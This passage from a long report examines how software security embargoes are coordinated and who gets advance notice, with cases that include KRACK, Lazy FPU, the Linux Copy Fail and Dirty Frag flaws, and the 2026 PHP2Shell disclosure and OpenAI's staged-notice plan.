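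KRACK attacked WPA2, the encryption that protected nearly all Wi-Fi networks, by making a device reuse an encryption key (Schneier, 2017, *New KRACK Attack Against Wi-Fi Encryption*). Mathy Vanhoef, who discovered the flaw, reported it to OpenBSD on 15 July 2017 with a suggested fix and planned to publish around the end of August. De Raadt objected that writing a fix and then holding it for a month discourages volunteers. Vanhoef then realised that the flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard, so it affected far more products than he had tested. He asked CERT/CC for help, and it notified vendors widely on 28 August. Publication moved to 16 October.

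OpenBSD released its fix on 30 August, 47 days before publication and two days after many vendors first heard of the flaw. Vanhoef's explanation appears in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, a discussion among BSD users. He wrote that he had let OpenBSD patch silently "as a compromise", and that this was a mistake because others might have rediscovered the flaw by studying the patch. He said OpenBSD would in future learn of flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

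OpenBSD's Stefan Sperling remembered it slightly differently. He said the project had thought from the start that six weeks was too long, had kept to the original date when Vanhoef extended the embargo, and had received "an agreeing nod". Fichtner (2017), replying in the users' discussion, pointed out that 30 August was the original deadline and hardly looked like a special concession.

Both accounts agree that Vanhoef consented, so OpenBSD did not break an agreement. Its patch still put users of other systems at risk, because anyone who understood it could have attacked devices whose makers had barely started work on a fix. Vanhoef's response was proportionate because he chose to give OpenBSD late notice rather than exclude it altogether. Late notice is the second of CERT/CC's three ways to handle a vendor that will not wait.

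Stack Clash is the stronger case against OpenBSD. Qualys, the security company that found this group of memory flaws, said OpenBSD had agreed to an embargo until 30 May 2017. Qualys learned on 18 and 19 May that OpenBSD had published fixes. It asked why, and said it got a reply but no explanation. The website isopenbsdsecu.re states that OpenBSD has never technically broken an embargo and treats the terms in this case as unknown. Qualys's account is more specific and, if accurate, means OpenBSD broke this embargo.

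### Lazy FPU and Foreshadow

In 2018 OpenBSD had not promised to keep the Lazy FPU flaw secret. The flaw lies in how some operating systems handle the processor's floating-point registers, which hold numbers for calculations and sometimes encryption keys. When the processor switches between programs, a "lazy" system leaves the old program's values in the registers until the new program needs them. Speculative execution lets the new program read those values before they are replaced. The fix is for the operating system to save and replace the values at every switch.

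Julian Stecklina of Amazon and Thomas Prescher of the German security company Cyberus Technology reported the flaw to Intel, with an embargo until August 2018. In June de Raadt discussed it at BSDCan, a conference for BSD developers. Colin Percival, a former FreeBSD security officer, wrote a working exploit within a couple of hours of hearing about it. By 13 June OpenBSD and DragonFly had published fixes, and Velvindron (2018), in *Intel FP security issue*, asked on a public list whether any reason remained to keep the embargo. Intel announced the flaw that day.

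Tetlow (2018) wrote in *Lazy FPU State Restore* that FreeBSD's development version had a fix for 64-bit machines but its stable versions did not yet have one. FreeBSD (2018) issued its formal advisory on 21 June, eight days after Intel's announcement. In a statement quoted in The Register's *Intel chip flaw* (2018), Intel called the threat moderate and urged others in the industry "to adhere to coordinated disclosure".

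Percival believed that somebody had leaked the flaw to de Raadt, and that de Raadt had chosen to publicise it instead of working with other vendors. He accepted that de Raadt had not broken an embargo he had agreed to. OpenBSD's developers said they had found the flaw themselves. That is possible, since Zdenek Sojka of the software company SYSGO also found it independently. If Percival was right, the leaker broke the embargo, and excluding OpenBSD had not prevented the leak. Even so, de Raadt could have fixed OpenBSD without discussing the flaw at a conference, where he gave a skilled listener enough detail to write an exploit.

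As a broader precaution, OpenBSD also disabled hyperthreading by default on Intel processors that month. Hyperthreading lets one core run two streams of instructions at once, which can make programs faster, but the two share the core's caches. OpenBSD's developers suspected that this sharing would make Spectre-like attacks easier. The Foreshadow attack, published two months later, could let code in one stream steal the other's data. De Raadt complained that Intel had given OpenBSD no notice of it.

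An excluded project can thus protect its users by switching off features that look dangerous, but this slows some programs whether or not a flaw exists, and it does not stop every form of the attack. OpenBSD still had to write specific fixes for Foreshadow after everyone else had published theirs.

### Is exclusion a fair penalty?

Stack Clash makes it easy to argue for excluding a project that breaks an embargo's terms. An embargo only works if every recipient waits, and OpenBSD released its patches while distributors were still preparing theirs. Red Hat later needed even more time, and the parties moved publication to 19 June. A finder who expects a repeat has good reason to exclude the project to protect the larger number of people who use other systems.

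OpenBSD's developers dispute that embargoes protect users. Ted Unangst argued that the time that matters runs from discovery until the user installs a fix, and that coordination necessarily lengthens it. He wrote that embargoes also leave out many of those affected, and that a company that advertises its early notice, as Cloudflare did, can attract customers and then claim a greater need for early notice. Sperling objected that secrecy leaves users exposed to insiders whose names OpenBSD did not know.

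These are good arguments for shorter embargoes and published lists of recipients. They are weaker for processor flaws, where a system may need changes that only the chipmaker can supply. One reader commented on LWN that if users have no practical fix, early publication helps attackers and does little for anyone else.

Excluding a project also creates a risk for those inside the embargo. Kernel developers who hear rumours and see unexplained patches will try to work out what is wrong, and if nobody has asked them to keep quiet, they can publish whatever they find. This happened with Meltdown and, by OpenBSD's account, with Lazy FPU. An invited project has more to leak but also a reason to wait. Inviting a project is probably less risky than excluding it if it has kept its past embargo agreements or was never offered one, but this may not be true of a project that published during an agreed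 embargo.

Late notice is a reasonable compromise when the fix is small. Vanhoef had already written a fix for KRACK, so OpenBSD could have managed with a few days' notice. With a processor flaw, however, late notice can amount to exclusion. OpenBSD's Meltdown fix took weeks, so a few days' warning would have made little difference.

The penalty should also fall on whoever broke the promise. Under the Linux procedure, an individual who breaks a promise loses access, while colleagues keep theirs. Leaving out OpenBSD punishes everyone who uses it, even over flaws about which its developers promised nothing. Neither penalty has a fixed end. A finder could give OpenBSD a chance to regain access by offering it a short embargo on a less serious flaw and seeing whether it waits.

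### Why Linux got in

Linux developers had earned some of their access. Torvalds had kept Intel's secrets for years without a contract, and Gleixner could point to a security team that had never leaked. After Stack Clash, OpenBSD could not claim a record without leaks.

Linux runs most of the large clouds, so Intel could not protect its biggest customers without kernel patches. That dependence, not a good record, explains why Intel negotiated with Linux at all. When Torvalds refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, Intel worked around his refusal. A small project that refused would probably have heard nothing, like NetBSD and illumos before Meltdown became public.

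The Linux procedure does little for these projects. Its response teams draw their experts from the Linux community, and its rules allow contact with other operating system makers only if the reporter has told them or decides to tell them. So Linux is included mainly because it is important to the chipmakers, and it must maintain a good record to stay included. The maintainers used that position well, but the rule they obtained doesn't cover other projects that have to repair their own kernels.

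Intel, AMD and Arm could easily extend the memorandum to any project that maintains a kernel for their processors and names someone to receive reports. NetBSD and illumos could then build the record that Linux already has. OpenBSD would have to decide whether to wait for embargoes to end like everyone else. If it declined, chipmakers would have a better reason to leave it out than the reputation it gained from other people's embargoes.

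## Copy Fail, 2026: a public fix and unprepared Linux distributions

On 29 April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed a Linux flaw called Copy Fail and published a working exploit. The kernel's developers had put a fix in their public code four weeks earlier, but most distributors had no update for their users to install, because nobody had told them the fix was urgent. The kernel's procedure for hardware embargoes does not cover ordinary bugs in Linux itself, such as Copy Fail.

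### The linux-distros list

Distributors can get advance notice through linux-distros, a private mailing list founded by a developer known as Solar Designer. Openwall publishes the list's rules in *Operating system distribution security contact lists* and names 21 members, including companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Red Hat and volunteer projects such as Debian, Gentoo and Slackware. A wider sister list also includes FreeBSD, NetBSD, Oracle Solaris and OmniOS, but not OpenBSD.

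An applicant must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days of disclosure. Openwall reasons that a slower distributor's users would gain little from a week's notice. A distributor that only rebuilds another's packages must explain how notice would help it release fixes sooner. Someone on the list, or long active in the field, must also vouch for the applicant, which favours applicants with contacts. But applications are public, so an outsider can check whether similar distributors got the same answer.

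Embargoes on the list can last 14 days at most, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven. Members may use what they learn only to prepare fixes for their users. They may not tell customers or the rest of their company, or include the fix in an update without explaining it. They may protect their own servers early only in rare, extreme cases, so Amazon's place on the list does not give its cloud the early protection that Xen normally allows. Members also share the work. Red Hat has volunteered to develop fixes, Ubuntu to test them and Amazon to watch for leaks.

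### Why the kernel team tells nobody

Anyone who finds a kernel flaw has to tell the kernel security team and wait for a fix before writing to linux-distros. The team finds the developers responsible for the faulty code and gets their fix into Torvalds's public version. "Once it lands in Linus's tree, our role is over," Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote in the mailing-list thread *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*. The team makes no announcements and has worked this way almost since it began in 2005, except for a period many years ago when it tried to work with the distributors' list.

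A separate group of volunteers assigns CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue, usually about a month after a fix reaches a public release. The two groups do not coordinate.

Telling distributors is therefore up to the finder, and the kernel's maintainers discourage it. They warn finders in their documentation not to contact linux-distros until they fully understand what this will require of them and of the kernel developers. Shepherd (2026), who took part in the same thread, thought the warning would put many people off. Kroah-Hartman replied, "Great, that's the intention!" and added that the list caused more problems than it was worth.

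Kroah-Hartman (2026) also gave a legal reason in another thread, *CVE-2026-31431*. He wrote that the team is not allowed to notify anyone ahead of time, because otherwise it would have to tell everyone about everything. He said government agencies had agreed to let the team operate only under this policy, but he did not name the agencies or cite a rule.

The two groups also count time differently. The 14 days on linux-distros run from the first message, while the kernel team counts any embargo from the moment a fix exists. This caused trouble for Qualys, the company that found Stack Clash, when it found flaws in AppArmor, a part of the kernel that restricts what programs can do. Qualys told linux-distros on 26 February 2026, when the patches seemed ready, but one had problems, and the kernel's developers merged the corrected set a few hours after the 14 days had run out.

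Qualys (2026) apologised on 12 March in *Multiple vulnerabilities in AppArmor*. It wrote that coordinating with both the kernel team and the list had become "increasingly difficult" because their policies were so different, and that from then on it would work only with the kernel team. It was reluctant to do this because the list's members had tested the patches thoroughly and prepared their updates in advance.

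### From report to exploit

Taeyang Lee of Theori found Copy Fail with the help of the company's AI tool, Xint Code, according to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). The flaw had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. It let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of that machine, so it was most dangerous on shared machines. Most dates up to publication come from UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026).

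| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reported the flaw to the kernel security team |
| 1 April | The fix entered the kernel's public code |
| 11 April | The two newest kernel series, 6.18 and 6.19, released the fix |
| 22 April | The flaw received a CVE number |
| 25 April | The CVE team gave it a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 |
| 29 April | Theori published the details and a working exploit |
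| 1 May | CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers were using |
| 6 May | CERT/CC notified vendors |
| 8 May | CERT/CC published its own note |

CERT/CC notified 23 vendors, including makers of network and storage equipment. By then the exploit had been public for a week.

Kroah-Hartman advises distributors to ship the latest kernel release. On 30 April he told a user that the flaw was "fixed a while ago in older kernel releases that you should already be running". But many distributors build on older series that the kernel's maintainers support for years, and James (2026), a Gentoo developer, had pointed out on 29 April that no series older than 6.18 had the fix. Another developer made the same point to Kroah-Hartman (2026) on 1 May, in *copy.fail and backport to LTS 6.12 and earlier*. A distributor that had kept up with every 6.12 release was therefore still vulnerable when the exploit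 came out.

### Who could have warned the distributors

No distributor seems to have had private notice. Openwall's log of reports to linux-distros does not include Copy Fail (Openwall, 2026). A member of Debian's security team said Debian found out like everyone else.

The kernel team knew more than the distributors. Brian Pak, Theori's chief executive, said the company had included "a fully working exploit" in its report, and had since learned that such details do not automatically reach distributors. James (2026) quoted Pak and concluded that the team had understood the danger from the start. Kroah-Hartman said he did not remember whether the report had included an exploit, because the team had handled hundreds or even thousands of reports since then. He wrote that the team gets such reports all the time, and that nothing marked this one as special until the finder released its exploit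 "to show off their tool". Both accounts could be true, since the team could have had the exploit for five weeks without knowing that Theori meant to publish it.

Kroah-Hartman also suggested that distributors should have noticed the severity score of 7.8, one of the few scores his colleagues had provided. Solar Designer (2026) found that the CVE team had scored 168 flaws on the same day. The others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8, so this one did not stand out. James added that the written explanation of the score did not describe the real danger, although a public mailing-list post of 27 March had already hinted at it.

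Solar Designer asked the kernel team to tell linux-distros, roughly a week before publication, about the few flaws the team expected to attract wide attention. Kroah-Hartman refused, for the legal reason he had given.

His refusal has an advantage, because nobody can buy or negotiate early notice from a team that gives none. But the case for refusing is weaker for the older kernels. The hardware procedure admits outside experts who help write fixes, and adapting this fix to 6.12 and earlier was that kind of work. Distributors that maintain older kernels routinely do such work, and the Debian team member said they would have liked the chance to help.

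Theori is more to blame than the kernel team, because it knew that an exploit existed and when it would become public. One message to linux-distros on 22 April would have given distributors a week's notice. Theori made things worse by saying on its website that most major distributions were already shipping the fix, when most were not.

Solar Designer was more lenient. He accepted that the instructions from the kernel team and his own list were discouraging, and said he couldn't really blame researchers for doing what Qualys had just announced it would do. Theori had reported the flaw to the code's maintainers and waited for them to fix it. That would be enough for a program that users download from its authors, but most people get Linux from a distributor.

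### Dirty Frag and the case against embargoes

The next finder, Hyunwoo Kim, did try to warn the distributors. He had found two kernel flaws, together called Dirty Frag, with much the same effect as Copy Fail. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reported that he told the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to a public development list. On 7 May at 15:01 UTC he wrote to linux-distros and asked for a five-day embargo, but it lasted four hours.

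*Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026), by the writer known as Jericho, explains how the embargo ended. Brad Spengler, a security developer who often draws attention to kernel changes that look like security fixes, posted a link to one such change without comment. A researcher called _SiCk, who had no inside knowledge of the embargo, worked out what the change fixed, wrote an exploit and published it on 7 May. Kim then published everything he had, with the distributors' agreement, although one of the two flaws still had no patch. Distributors had to rush out their updates (Infosecurity Magazine, *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

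Jericho argues that embargoes among many vendors no longer hold. Each vendor adds dozens of people who know the secret. A single open-source project can also reveal it by publishing its fix, since hundreds or perhaps thousands of researchers read such fixes for clues. Researchers have also been finding the same flaws independently for more than 25 years, and Jericho expects AI tools to make this much more common.

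Dirty Frag supports the point about public fixes, because Kim's patches had been on a public list for about a week before he asked for secrecy. His embargo therefore covered little more than the explanation and the exploit. But judging by the linux-distros log, short embargoes can still work. Openwall recorded ten embargoes on kernel flaws from June to October 2026. They lasted between two and seven days, and none ended more than about five hours early. One began on 13 July with a message headed as advance notice of an exploit, which is close to what Solar Designer had wanted for Copy Fail.

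Readers cannot tell from the log whether attackers quietly worked out any of these flaws from public fixes. A week of secrecy among about 20 distributors also provides little evidence about embargoes of several months, such as Meltdown's, which are Jericho's stronger examples.

Being on the list doesn't guarantee good handling either. On 18 March a finder reported another kernel flaw to linux-distros, with publication planned for 31 March. The flaw became public on 7 May, 50 days after the report, although the limit is 14 days. James (2026), in *Linux kernel*, quoted Solar Designer as saying that "literally everyone dropped the ball", including two distributors that had volunteered for the work.

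Solar Designer's posts about Copy Fail persuaded Qualys to try the linux-distros list again. Qualys reported a new kernel flaw to the kernel team on 11 May, and Torvalds published the fix on 14 May. That evening Qualys told the list, and just over three hours later it posted a short public warning. It withheld the full details and its exploits until 20 May. By then most distributions had updated their kernels, and Qualys thought the arrangement had "worked reasonably well".

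The private notice lasted only an evening, so it cannot have contributed much to this result. Distributors benefited mainly from the public warning and the five days without a published exploit, and they had almost the same amount of time whether or not they were on the list. Attackers could also learn from the warning which fix to study. This is a real drawback, but skilled readers can find such a fix without being told, as Dirty Frag had shown a week earlier. Theori could have issued a public warning without an exploit on 1 April, at no risk of favouring anyone.

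### Were the large distributors ahead?

The four weeks between the Copy Fail fix and the exploit could have given some organisations a head start. This was not embargo favouritism in the sense used in the first section, because nobody chose favourites. But a company that pays engineers to read kernel changes might have recognised the danger in early April and repaired its systems, while a three-person distributor had no time to look. If so, warning nobody would have favoured the same large organisations that usually get private notice.

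The dates on which distributions released fixes do not bear this out.

| Distribution | First fixed kernel | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Fedora | By 30 April, through routine updates | Probably none |
| Debian | 30 April | 1 |
| AlmaLinux | 1 May | 2 |
| SUSE | By 4 May | 5 at most |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux | 4 May | 5 |
| Rocky Linux | Expected 7–8 May | 8–9 |
| Ubuntu | By 19 May | 20 at most |

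Theori had confirmed the flaw on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE. All four have a large company behind them, and none had an update ready when the exploit came out. Red Hat's tracker had listed the flaw since 22 April, but the description was the kernel developers' technical note, which did not mention any danger. Red Hat's *Bug 2460538 (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) shows the first fix at 21:20 UTC on 4 May. That morning, a customer had asked on the same page when to expect a fix and remarked that "even almalinux" had released updates.

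AlmaLinux, a smaller distribution that normally follows Red Hat, had built fixed kernels for all its supported versions on the day of publication (AlmaLinux, 2026). Its technical committee decided not to wait for Red Hat, and it released the kernels on the evening of 1 May after asking users to help test them. Rocky Linux also follows Red Hat but did wait, which put it about a week behind AlmaLinux. On 6 May its users were still a day or two from a fix, according to Linuxfabrik's *Kernel Vulnerability 'Copy Fail' (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026).

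The choice of kernel also mattered. Fedora follows the newest kernel series, so it got the fix without any special effort. Debian, where a volunteer did most of the work, released its update about nine hours after the kernel's maintainers had prepared a fixed version of 6.12. The lack of that fix, rather than a shortage of staff, had probably delayed Debian.

Ubuntu's response is harder to classify. Ubuntu's *USN-8226-1* (2026) describes an update, sent out on 30 April, that stopped the faulty part of the kernel from loading. This protected Ubuntu users before most others had a fix, but it broke any program that needed that part. Ubuntu began an early round of kernel releases on 3 May, and its *USN-8277-1* (2026) lists fixed kernels on 19 May, but some Ubuntu users may have had one earlier.

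Large distributors also have more to repair. Between 4 and 19 May, Red Hat issued 34 update notices related to the flaw, many of them for old versions that customers pay it to maintain, whereas AlmaLinux had three main versions to repair. A week's notice would therefore have helped Red Hat at least as much as its smaller competitors. If Red Hat had started on 22 April and worked at the same speed, its main versions would have been ready before the exploit became public.

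These dates show only when distributors' users could install a fix. A cloud company that builds its own kernels could have read the public change in early April and quietly fixed its servers, and its competitors and customers would have had no way to know.

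## PHP2Shell, 2026: staged advance notice for flaws found with AI

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released fixes for two flaws that let strangers run their own code on a web server. A security firm using an OpenAI model had reported the first flaw ten weeks earlier. Close to 100 vendors received advance notice and prepared in secret, whereas nobody had warned Linux distributors about Copy Fail that spring. The flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned release date.

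### A repair that stalled in 2024

PHP limits how much memory each web page request can use and stops the request with an error if it needs more. If a request reached the limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid, which an attacker could exploit to run code. On servers where PHP runs inside Apache, a widely used web server, this worked with the default settings and before any of the site's own code had run, so writing that code carefully gave no protection. The second flaw also came from PHP's error handling, and it let one request use memory left over from an earlier one. The two flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

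The first signs of the memory flaw date from 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, had arranged the language's first outside security audit in years. A developer noticed the problem while fixing one of the auditors' findings. The security team could imagine an attack but could not find a way to carry one out. It worked on several repairs, each with a drawback such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing the wrong repair, so work stopped and restarted for months.

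Greig (2026) wrote in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that officials took no action in 2024. The foundation described repeated failed attempts and called the delay "a structural failure". The stalled repair left users exposed for far longer than the embargo that followed.

In the summer of 2026 PHP joined Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. The security firm Calif began examining PHP under the programme on 30 July and reported an attack that needed no special conditions on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Volker Dusch, a security engineer working with the foundation, said that Calif had emailed him asking for an urgent meeting and already had a small exploit running (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). The cloud security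 company Wiz sent further ways to attack the fault on 24 August, and OpenAI sent more on 18 September.

From 11 August, everyone who worked on security at the foundation made the repair their top priority. Three of its paid developers worked day and night on PHP's code. The same mistake could occur in many places, and Dusch said missing one would have meant another release. The parties planned to publish on 22 October, 72 days after the first report. That is well over the 45 days CERT/CC generally allows, but only a third of the time Intel had to prepare for Meltdown and Spectre.

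### Who had to prepare, and who heard early

PHP's maintainers publish source code, but most site owners get PHP from a distributor such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, or in a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. PHP has official images on Docker Hub, a public image library, and other publishers build their own images on top of these. Those publishers can only rebuild their images once the official ones contain the fix. Many smaller sites rely on a hosting company to install and update PHP. A fix released only on PHP's own website would therefore have protected very few people on the first day.

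Old versions made the work harder. The maintainers support PHP 8.2 and later, but Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that Wiz had found at least one of the flaws in every version released in the past decade. Greig cited a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on unsupported versions. The maintainers helped distributors adapt the fix to some of these older versions, but the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

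| Who heard early | Who reached them | What they could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Distributors and publishers of container images | Mainly PHP's maintainers, it seems | Updated packages and images |
| Large cloud hosts | OpenAI and Wiz | Updates and temporary protections |
| Cloudflare and other firewall providers | PHP's maintainers | Rules that block attacks |
| Chainguard, a publisher of container images | One of the original researchers | Fixed images |
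| The White House, CISA and governments abroad | OpenAI and its partners | Public warnings |

PHP's maintainers had no direct contacts at the large cloud hosts, so OpenAI and Wiz approached those companies for them. The firewall providers filter traffic before it reaches a website and can block requests that look like a known attack. This protects sites that are slow to install the fix or that run a version that has no fix.

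*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and its partners also told government agencies before the public, including the White House's Super Intelligence Force and Office of the National Cyber Director, CISA, and foreign agencies. On the day of the release, CISA had an alert ready that told people to patch immediately. US-CERT had no such chance to prepare before Meltdown became public.

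Most recipients' notification dates are not public. Chainguard received the full details on 17 October, five days before the planned release. The foundation describes weeks of preparation by many parties, so some recipients must have heard much earlier. Nobody seems to have published a list of the nearly 100 vendors.

It is also unclear whether anyone told small hosts before the news leaked, since Dusch mentioned only large ones. Nor is it clear whether anyone told the volunteer who runs ppa:ondrej/php, a source of PHP updates for many Linux servers. *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer* (Moren, 2026) points out how much depends on him. He may well have been among the recipients, since PHP's developers could hardly overlook him, but nothing confirms when he got the patch.

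### How the secret came out

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 October | A researcher told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP |
| 17 October | Amazon recorded an attempted attack, which it reported later |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online |
| 20 October, later | PHP moved the release forward by a day |
| Half an hour after that | Calif posted a video of its exploit by mistake |
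| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare switched on its firewall rules |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard published images containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP released the fix |

The leak began when petecooper, a user of the forum Hacker News who had made no promise of secrecy, wrote that a "reliable source" expected an announcement on 22 October about two extremely serious PHP flaws. Copies spread quickly, and a post on X gave the CVE numbers. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real and under embargo, as Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) recounts.

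The forum user later apologised, writing that they had wanted to alert people who plan around PHP's regular releases and had not known of an embargo (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). Their contact had told them there was none, so somebody who knew the date had passed it on without saying it was under embargo. Other users were also leaking the news.

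Distributors were still packaging the fix, so PHP could not publish it that evening and announced a release for the next day. Calif's video then showed the exploit working against several targets and revealed more about the flaws. Calif deleted the video, but copies remained, and the foundation said these had sped up other people's attempts to write an exploit. Several supposed exploits appeared overnight. Dusch checked some and found that they worked only against a specially modified container.

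Site owners now knew that a severe flaw existed but had no patch to install. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, some before the patches were out. When the patches arrived, many operators spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to check that it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A few days' notice of the release date would have let them do most of this beforehand.

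### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard published its fixed images more than six hours before everyone else, so anyone could download one and study the fix while users of other distributors were still waiting for theirs. The foundation accused the company of disregarding "weeks of work by many parties".

According to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the decision on LinkedIn, giving three reasons. He said Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with very little effort on the night it heard the researcher's hint, so others could do the same. He also said much was already public by Tuesday evening. His main reason was that several security vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed exploits "in the wild", meaning in use against real systems, and the usual guidelines allow early release in that case. He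 added that the images were free for anyone to use and that he had notified the group immediately.

Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member who wrote the foundation's statement, replied that this was false. "There were no confirmed exploits," he wrote, only people probing servers and trying to exploit them. The security team had found no working exploit in public by the time of the release. Adermann also said that Chainguard had acted without communicating with PHP's team. Lorenc may have told the other vendors but not the maintainers. Neither man said exactly who was told what.

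They agree that people were attempting attacks. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, also reported that several security companies had seen attempts before the patches came out. Amazon's record is the most interesting because it dates from four days before the release, when nothing was public. That attempt may have come from an attacker who had found the flaw independently, someone who had heard about it through a recipient, or a researcher testing an idea. It suggests that the secret was less well kept than the people given advance notice believed. But it does not show that anyone broke into a server, and it became known too late to have justified Lorenc's decision.

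Even if Lorenc was right about the attacks, they were a reason to bring the release forward for everybody. FIRST likewise advises ending an embargo when attackers are using a flaw. Adermann said the group had repeatedly reviewed the timing as news came in, so Chainguard could have argued within the group for an earlier release. By acting alone, it protected people who already used its images or could switch to them overnight, but not others, such as a hospital that gets PHP from Ubuntu.

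Cloudflare also protected its customers early, almost eleven hours before the release, but PHP's maintainers had wanted firewall providers to do this. An attacker can learn less from firewall rules than from a published image, which contains the repaired program itself. The rules stay on the provider's machines, and an outsider can only guess at them by sending requests and seeing which ones fail. Cloudflare's rules didn't protect sites that use no such service, so those sites were behind Cloudflare's customers in any case.

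Lorenc apologised for the extra stress on PHP's maintainers but stood by the decision. The maintainers would now have a fair reason to notify Chainguard later than others next time, as Vanhoef did with OpenBSD after KRACK. But the delay might not achieve much, because Chainguard can find a flaw overnight from a hint.

The harm from those six hours was probably small. Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that mass website hacks had been "largely averted" by 30 October. But on 4 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a new exploit, which chained flaws together, was causing serious damage on servers. A fix had been available for two weeks by then, so these attacks are better evidence of slow updates than of harm from the embargo.

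### A precedent from 2008

Katie Moussouris, who helped to organise an earlier disclosure on this scale, thought the elements were familiar. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses. Attackers could use the flaw to send people to a false site. Many companies made DNS software, so Kaminsky asked Moussouris, then at Microsoft, to help gather the people who needed to work together on fixes.

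Their patches had the advantage over PHP's of not immediately revealing the flaw, and Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public until people had installed them. According to Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, operators had 13 days before the security company Matasano accidentally published the details. PHP's operators had no such interval, because the announcement of the fix also pointed to technical details and Calif's video had circulated the night before.

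Moussouris doubts that anyone could repeat Kaminsky's request, because the research community is now too large to be asked politely for silence. Each finder also adds a party to the embargo, and PHP2Shell had three finders before any vendor had heard of it. Dusch gave a second reason for doubt: people can now turn a patch, or even a finished program, into an exploit much faster than before. If so, a disguised patch would hide less than it did in 2008, and both secrecy before the release and the choice of who gets to prepare would matter more.

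### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a standard way to make that choice for flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz describes the plan in detail. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a post named after the programme, says the company had led a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security providers for two months, while PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes.

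The first stage involves the maintainers, researchers and technical partners, who confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, and write and test a fix. Their testing includes using powerful AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws. The second stage gives advance notice to organisations that need to prepare something. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, a host might test a temporary protection, and a firewall provider might write rules. The third stage brings in governments.

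Once the fix and the publication plan are firm, the maintainers give advance notice to more distributors, hosts and operators. This fourth stage is the one that could include small organisations. In the fifth stage, after the release, those involved publish guidance and keep helping operators install the fix. The participants would revisit the timetable if attackers used the flaw, news of it leaked, a public patch revealed it or slow repairs increased the risk to users.

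Who hears early depends on an organisation's protective role, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should meet the same criteria, and the maintainers make the final decision. Recipients get only the information their work requires, so one company might receive the traces an attack leaves in network logs, while another gets a working exploit.

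These criteria closely match the first section's test for favouritism. They do not include size or payment, and OpenAI explicitly states that similar cases should be treated alike, which neither the chipmakers in 2017 nor CERT/CC's guide did. But the plan came out of the PHP response, so an overlooked host could not have cited it as published rules in August.

### A large host, a small host and a volunteer

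Suppose a large cloud host runs PHP for two million websites and protects all of them. A faulty update could break thousands of sites at once, so the host needs days to test the fix and install it in batches. It has a security team and has kept secrets before. It meets all three criteria and belongs in the second stage.

A small host with 40 servers and 3,000 customers' websites has the same protective role, but how long it needs depends on where its PHP comes from. If it uses Ubuntu's packages, it can update in an evening and has nothing to install until Ubuntu is ready, so the second criterion reasonably puts it behind the large host. It would still gain from knowing the date and which settings to change. One temporary protection in PHP's advice, switching off a feature that reports upload progress, takes minutes.

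That advice would also have told attackers where to look, so it would have made sense to send it to small hosts only a day or two before the release. A public notice giving only the release date, like OpenSSL's in 2016, would have reached them all equally, though Chainguard's experience suggests that even announcing a date is now risky.

The answer changes if the small host still offers PHP 7.4 and builds it from source. The project no longer supports that version, so the host has to adapt the fix itself, perhaps with one engineer, and may need longer than the large host. By OpenAI's criteria, it should be in the second stage too.

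The third criterion is the hardest for a small host to meet, because such a host has probably never received an embargoed report. OpenAI's plan leaves open what counts as evidence that an organisation can handle sensitive information. Maintainers could accept a signed promise, as in the first section's example of two cloud hosts, and at first give a newcomer the date and the settings but not the exploit.

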